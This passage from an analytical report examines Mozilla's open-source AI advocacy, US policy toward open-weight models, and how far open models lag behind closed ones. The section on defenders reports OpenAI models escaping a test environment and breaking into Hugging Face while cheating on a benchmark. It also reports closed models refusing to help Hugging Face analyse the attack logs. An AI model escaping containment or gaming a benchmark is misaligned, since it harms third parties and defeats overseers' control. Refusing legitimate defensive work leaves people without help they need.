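The policy priorities are more specific about binding rules. Mozilla repeated Tiwari's call for a federal privacy law and asked for it to include protections specific to AI. It also asked for independent researchers to have access to data from large platforms and from companies that provide AI models. In *Sign the Petition*, the Mozilla Foundation called for "enforceable regulations" and rejected self-regulation. The White House instead concentrated on removing rules that might slow AI down.

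**Energy and skills.** Mozilla wanted the government to work with companies to collect and share data on how much energy AI uses. The White House was more interested in increasing the supply of power. The two were closer on skills. Mozilla had asked for investment in community colleges, apprenticeships and retraining, and the White House also supported the last two.

When the plan matched a request from Mozilla, others had usually made the same request. The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta, also asked the administration to use open-source models, formalize NAIRR and avoid export controls on open models. The White House received more than 10,000 comments. Mozilla got the least of what it asked for on competition and accountability, where its requests would have imposed duties on large companies.

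### The attempts to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. Three weeks later, the White House proposed in its Action Plan to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

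Mozilla's documented position concerns privacy. It asked Congress for a strong federal law in its policy priorities, but also told states to pass their own "to fill the gap". It supported a California bill requiring browsers to offer a setting that tells websites not to sell or share a person's data. A broad ban on state AI laws would be hard to reconcile with this position, at least where those laws protect personal data. But Mozilla could want states to regulate privacy and still want a single national rule for publishing model weights, so its privacy position doesn't show what it thought of the ban as a whole.

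### Canada and the "middle powers"

By 2026 Mozilla was also seeking support outside the United States. In *Mozilla President*, a Fortune article published on 29 June, Surman (2026) called on "middle-power" countries to form an open-source coalition. He noted that the American government had recently suspended access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, alarming governments and companies that feared losing technology they used. He praised Canada's national AI strategy, the European Union's plan to favour open source in government purchasing, and a British fund for open-source developers.

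Mozilla had made a very different argument in Washington, where it told American officials that open-source AI would strengthen American influence by getting other countries to use American technology. Surman told the other countries that it would make them more independent. Both claims can be partly true. A country that builds on an American open-weight model adopts American technology but doesn't need permission to keep using its copy, so the United States gains less influence than Mozilla implied in Washington.

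On 17 September 2026 Mozilla and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, announced a project, supported by the Canadian government, to build a free software layer that makes open models easier for organisations to run on their own machines. It consists of a published standard, which lets users replace any component with a better one, and a working system that organisations can install. In Mozilla's example, a small manufacturer uses the system as a private assistant that searches the company's manuals and old project files, helps staff draft reports and helps programmers write code.

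The project started with $5 million, though Mozilla's wording leaves it unclear whether Mozilla or the government provided it. Hypertec, a Canadian hardware company, promised another $1 million for the first year. These are small sums for AI, but the project uses existing open models, so it doesn't have to pay to train a leading one.

Canada backed a project that Mozilla was helping to run, while Washington adopted some policies that Mozilla happened to support. The Canadian project isn't a clear case of public AI, though, because companies haven't ignored the need it addresses. Many would like to sell AI assistants to manufacturers. The better argument for public support is that hospitals, charities and small governments could use the same free layer, and that Canada would depend less on foreign suppliers.

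### Can public AI compete, and who would control it?

The most obvious objection to public AI is cost. When Mozilla launched its plan, it estimated that nonprofit AI labs had put nearly $1 billion into open-source AI, compared with hundreds of billions for private AI. The government's request for FASST was $455 million, according to Sitaraman and Pascal. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, complains that policy papers on the subject often rely on ideas that are six months out of date. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* similarly argues against a government-run model because the state can't keep up with technology companies.

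Mozilla replies that public projects can build on one another's open work and concentrate on needs the market neglects. This is convincing for a tool that detects illegal mines, because it doesn't need the world's best model. But Mozilla also wanted developers to create open-source models that are "competitive with private AI initiatives" and a public sector large enough to be a "meaningful counterweight". It hasn't shown how public AI could do that on a small fraction of what private companies spend. Bertelsmann Stiftung describes two ways forward. Governments can spend on computing at a scale comparable to the companies', or they can accept dependence on private computing and seek independence in models and applications. Most of Mozilla's requests fit the second approach.

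Political control is a problem even if the money is available. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge the US government's history of spying on civil rights leaders and collecting data in bulk, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. Mozilla wants to spread the work across countries and sectors so that nobody controls all of it. This protects the wider system, but a project that depends on one government's grant is still exposed to political control.

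A government can also exert control through what it buys. In the Action Plan, the White House said agencies should buy language models only from developers who keep them objective and free of ideological bias, which leaves officials to judge what counts as bias. Mozilla wants agencies to support open-source AI through their purchasing, so open-source developers would face the same pressure. Open weights offer some protection, since people can keep using an earlier version if they distrust a later one.

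Public money may also go to the companies that public AI is supposed to counterbalance. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that NAIRR isn't "truly public", because it depends on dominant AI firms for computing power and other resources. Researchers who learn to work on one company's cloud may later become its paying customers.

Mozilla's proposals partly address this objection. It asked the Energy Department to consider competition when choosing suppliers and to buy hardware from American start-ups when possible. But in the same filing it cited NAIRR as an example of how companies could commit resources to a public programme, which is the feature Sitaraman and Pascal object to. The project with Mila does more to avoid the large cloud companies, because organisations can run the software on their own machines. Those organisations will still need chips, and Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that even governments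 that build their own data centres rely on Nvidia.

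## Has Mozilla's case held up as open models became more capable?

Mozilla's argument about competition has held up better than its argument about safety. Open models now come close to the best closed ones, as Mozilla hoped, but nobody can take back a model's weights once they are released, and that matters more as models become more capable.

### Why Washington returned to open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the launch prompted an industry campaign to defend open weights.

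American officials suspected that Chinese developers were partly copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. For example, a developer might send millions of questions to Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, and train its own model on the answers. This takes far less computing power than starting from scratch. In April the White House had alleged that foreign organisations, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale, though it also called legitimate distillation important, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

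*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered responding with limits on government purchasing, security warnings, and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have required Americans to have a licence to use the listed labs' technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions. So the debate was mostly about whether Americans could use Chinese models, whereas in 2023 and 2024 Mozilla had mostly defended developers' freedom to publish.

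Meanwhile the government was taking more control of closed models. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review before release and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. The Next Web reported that Anthropic switched both off worldwide because it couldn't practically enforce a nationality rule across a shared cloud service. They returned on 1 July.

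*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was also deciding which companies could use new frontier models, though a White House official denied that it approved releases. An October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats this as licensing in practice.

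This doesn't fit Surman's 2023 prediction very well. He expected licensing to protect the biggest AI companies, but the first to suffer were Anthropic and OpenAI. But it supports Mozilla's warning about depending on one supplier, because Anthropic's customers lost access to two models overnight, while anyone with a downloaded model could have kept using it.

### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July Mozilla and 24 other organisations published an open letter. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among them. The signatories argued that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training it themselves or paying top prices for every task. They also argued open weights increase competition and give customers control over their own data.

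The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases the weights, it loses control of them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they thought a ban was the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and outsiders can study an open model and help fix it.

They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a common way to improve models, which Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found surprising. They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with unlawful copying, but didn't say how to distinguish it from legitimate copying. For instance, it isn't clear whether they would consider it unlawful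 for a company to break a rival's terms of service by training on the answers of the rival's model.

The list of signatories grew quickly. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 on the first day, including OpenAI. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later version, adds Google and Amazon. Microsoft closed the list after more than 270 had signed, but Anthropic was not among them.

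The letter overlaps with what Mozilla said in 2023, but leaves out much of it:

| Issue | Mozilla in 2023 | The 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of open models | People can abuse them, but the same is true of proprietary technology | Open weights have distinct risks because developers lose control of them |
| Safety benefits | Outside scrutiny makes AI safer | The same, and defenders need equally capable models |
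| Competition | Restrictive licensing would protect the largest companies | Premature restrictions would stifle competition or push innovation overseas |
| Rules for developers | Binding rules, including for open-source developers | No new duties; protections should address "real and demonstrated harms" |
| Liability | Depends on where the harm came from and who could best prevent it | Not mentioned |
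| Meaning of "open" | Not everything labelled open deserves the name | Anyone can download, inspect, modify and run the model |

The first row is a real concession, because the 2026 signatories accepted that publishing weights creates a problem of its own.

The letter's omission of rules for developers matters more. Surman had told the Senate that every project should meet "minimum criteria of responsible release". While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Mozilla had asked how regulators could encourage open source without excusing it from necessary compliance. A senator who read only the letter wouldn't learn that Mozilla has wanted developers to have legal duties. Mozilla may still hold its earlier views, since a letter that hundreds of companies can sign will leave things out.

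### Signing beside Big Tech

Less than a month before the letter, Surman called for an open-source "rebel alliance" that could end Big Tech's dominance of AI. Mozilla then signed alongside Microsoft and Meta, and later alongside Google, which supplies most of Mozilla's income.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), wrote that Mozilla was very different from many of the letter's signatories and didn't always agree with them, but believed in its "spirit and substance." That is a reasonable basis for a coalition. Mozilla had also worked with companies before, as several people from Meta signed its 2023 letter.

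The signatories had commercial reasons to agree. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. 虎嗅网's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, notes that one signatory, the American Innovators Network, is a lobbying group founded by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, both of which also signed separately.

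This is consistent with Surman's warning that companies use openness as a facade. But he had also wanted regulators to go easier on small nonprofits than on large companies. On this point, the letter Mozilla signed is weaker than Mozilla's own position. It doesn't distinguish between the two, so the restraint it recommends would protect Meta as much as a university lab.

### More competition, mostly from China

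The first edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published in July and updated in September, reports that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. In August the Chinese developer DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Eight of the ten most used models there were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

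In 2024 the NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to change competition much among the makers of the most advanced models. That looks too pessimistic now that Kimi K3 has been released. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the NTIA was probably right that a challenger needs enormous computing power. Open weights have produced strong rivals to the leading American companies, but few of those rivals are small.

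Krikorian wrote that open models do "about a third of the world's AI work" and collect about 4% of the money. The first figure is doubtful. In an interview, Artifacts' *Open it up*, he described it as roughly a third of the traffic on OpenRouter. That traffic excludes everyone who uses ChatGPT directly, and OpenRouter probably attracts developers who like to switch models, so the true share could be much lower.

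Mozilla's survey also found that 79% of developers use open models but only 51% have put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla attributed the difference mainly to poor tools and support.

Krikorian acknowledged that the dominance of Chinese developers is a "concentration risk", as is American dominance of closed models. Mozilla originally worried that a few companies would control AI. Open weights reduce companies' control over copies people already have, but a handful of companies still decide whether to release the next version.

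### How far behind are open models?

Recent estimates put the best open models about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on what researchers measure.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models' cyberattack skills on specific tasks and simulated networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

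Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of general ability. It found that since January 2026, open models had lagged by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months and seven points, so open models may be catching up in hacking but not overall.

Mozilla's headline figure sounds smaller, but two models a few points apart can also be a few months apart. Mozilla announced a performance gap of "just 3%" in July, and in September put the best open model three points behind the leader on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. When it looked at how long a task models can complete, it found a lag of about 4.4 months, close to Epoch AI's figure.

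Open models are also weaker on some tasks than their average scores suggest. Mozilla reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional work, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. In a test that required finding several facts in a very long text, a closed Google model scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

### Nobody can recall a published model

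If a developer learns that its new closed model can help someone build a biological weapon, it can block that user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once the developer has published a model's weights, it can do none of this, because it doesn't know who has copies and can't change them.

Anyone with a copy of an open model can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and some open models rarely refuse them even without retraining. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and potentially harmful biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of them, and it was only a few months behind leading closed models in those fields.

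The short lag makes this more serious, because an open model may offer a dangerous ability a few months after a closed one, whatever the closed model's company does to keep it from criminals. The Decoder reported AISI's warning that this leaves defenders less time to prepare. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies appear to have concluded that nobody can still limit powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users.

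Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the objection in a company statement three days after the letter. He disagreed that wider access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from restrictions on its open rivals, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

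Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests, not a ban. The tests would apply before release to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. He also said testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

If developers couldn't release models that failed the tests, the requirement to pass them would in effect be a licence. But it is also close to Surman's "minimum criteria of responsible release". Mozilla's 2023 position has more in common with Amodei's proposal than the argument over the letter suggests.

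The NTIA's marginal-risk test, which Mozilla supported, now gives mixed results. An American open model with the same abilities as Kimi K3, which is already available, might add little danger, but one that was clearly better at hacking or biology would add more. Mozilla would also need to show that the NTIA's reassuring 2024 judgment about weapons of mass destruction still holds for each new generation of models, which it can't do with performance rankings.

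### Defenders, closed models and the limits of a ban

The best evidence for Mozilla's side comes from an attack in July. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Closed commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, according to Axios. Hugging Face used open models on its own machines instead.

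This is a strong example because the defender needed help urgently and the closed models' safeguards got in the way. Closed companies could partly solve this by giving trusted defenders special access, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for selected partners. But someone has to choose those partners, and a small organisation may not be on the list when it is attacked.

The attack also shows that closed models aren't automatically safe, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should have published the weights, because OpenAI could still retrain or shut down its models afterwards. It couldn't have done that to copies held by thousands of other people.

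On enforcement, Krikorian replied that a company's power to cut off users comes from its contract with them, so it applies only to its own customers. Most of the labs that publish leading open-weight models are also outside Washington's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. He added in the Artifacts interview that a ban wouldn't stop bad actors and would leave much of the internet without experience of the technology until a breach happened.

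This argument is convincing against a ban on Chinese models. A ban would take a cheap tool away from law-abiding start-ups without stopping criminal gangs, which would ignore it. Amodei agrees, writing that the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Mozilla's case is much less convincing as a defence of publishing every new American model. Washington can intervene before an American developer releases a model's weights, and a criminal who wants the most capable model may still need an account with a company that keeps its weights private and can close the account. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that controls can work, but only at the right points.

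Krikorian wanted developers to build open guardrails. Artifacts describes one example from Mozilla.ai, a library that lets developers combine safety filters from different providers. The library should help a company that wants to use an open model responsibly, but an attacker would leave the filters out.

### Should regulators judge the model or the whole system?

Mozilla's more developed answer is a framework that began in 2024, when Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. Surman and others published the result as *Unpacking Open Source AI* in Communications of the ACM, a computing journal. Surman summarised it in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* in August 2026.

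Surman and his co-authors grade openness by component. A developer might publish the weights, some of the code and none of the training data, so calling its model "open" or "closed" doesn't show what outsiders can check. This is a useful correction to the July letter, which compares open weights with open-source software, because nobody can read billions of weights line by line the way programmers read source code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

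The framework's other main idea is that safety depends on the whole system. For example, a hospital that uses an open-weight model to answer patients' questions could filter dangerous advice, limit who can log in, keep records and have nurses review difficult cases. A regulator who tested only the weights would miss all these protections, and might also miss risks the hospital had added, such as access to medical records.

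This works well for the hospital, because the regulator knows who runs the system and can require changes. It doesn't answer the objection about irreversible release, because someone else can download the same weights and build a system with no filters, records or nurses. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore consider the most dangerous system people could realistically build, as well as the one it recommends.

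Considering the attacker's whole system can still make a model seem less dangerous, because an attacker also needs hardware, skill and, for a biological weapon, materials and a laboratory. In Mozilla's September figures, the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that runs on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. So a lone attacker with one chip can't run the strongest open models, though a criminal group or a government might be able to. The framework deliberately doesn't prescribe a correct level of openness, so regulators must decide how much of this risk to accept.

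### What Washington decided

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its plan for reviewing advanced models before release. The plan exempted American open-weight models, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people who spoke to American media, reports that developers would voluntarily submit for review only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. The government might still review open models later if their abilities improved sharply.

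The exemption came 11 days after the letter, but that is weak evidence that the letter caused it. The White House had supported open models since its 2025 Action Plan, and its AI adviser David Sacks had publicly championed them. The exemption also went further than Mozilla's 2023 position, which would have required both open and closed projects to meet minimum standards.

Support for open models had limits. Later in August, the White House named 15 technologies as critical to national security and left out open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). That month, the Open Source Initiative was still warning its members that Washington was considering trade block-lists and executive orders aimed at open models (OSI, 2026, *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*).

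In the September edition of its report, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". There is good evidence of the debate, but a search found no order, rule or official statement recording a decision against a ban. Officials may have rejected the idea privately, postponed it or lost interest, so it is safer to say that Washington hadn't imposed a ban.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it. Zhou describes narrower measures, including bans on government purchases of Chinese models. Anthropic had also made its own models harder to distil, partly by limiting users' edits to earlier parts of a conversation.

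In early December there was still no general ban on open-weight models and no law protecting them. The administration hadn't published its review framework, and in November it was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) had urged the government in September to make safer American open models a national priority. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still asking Congress to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).
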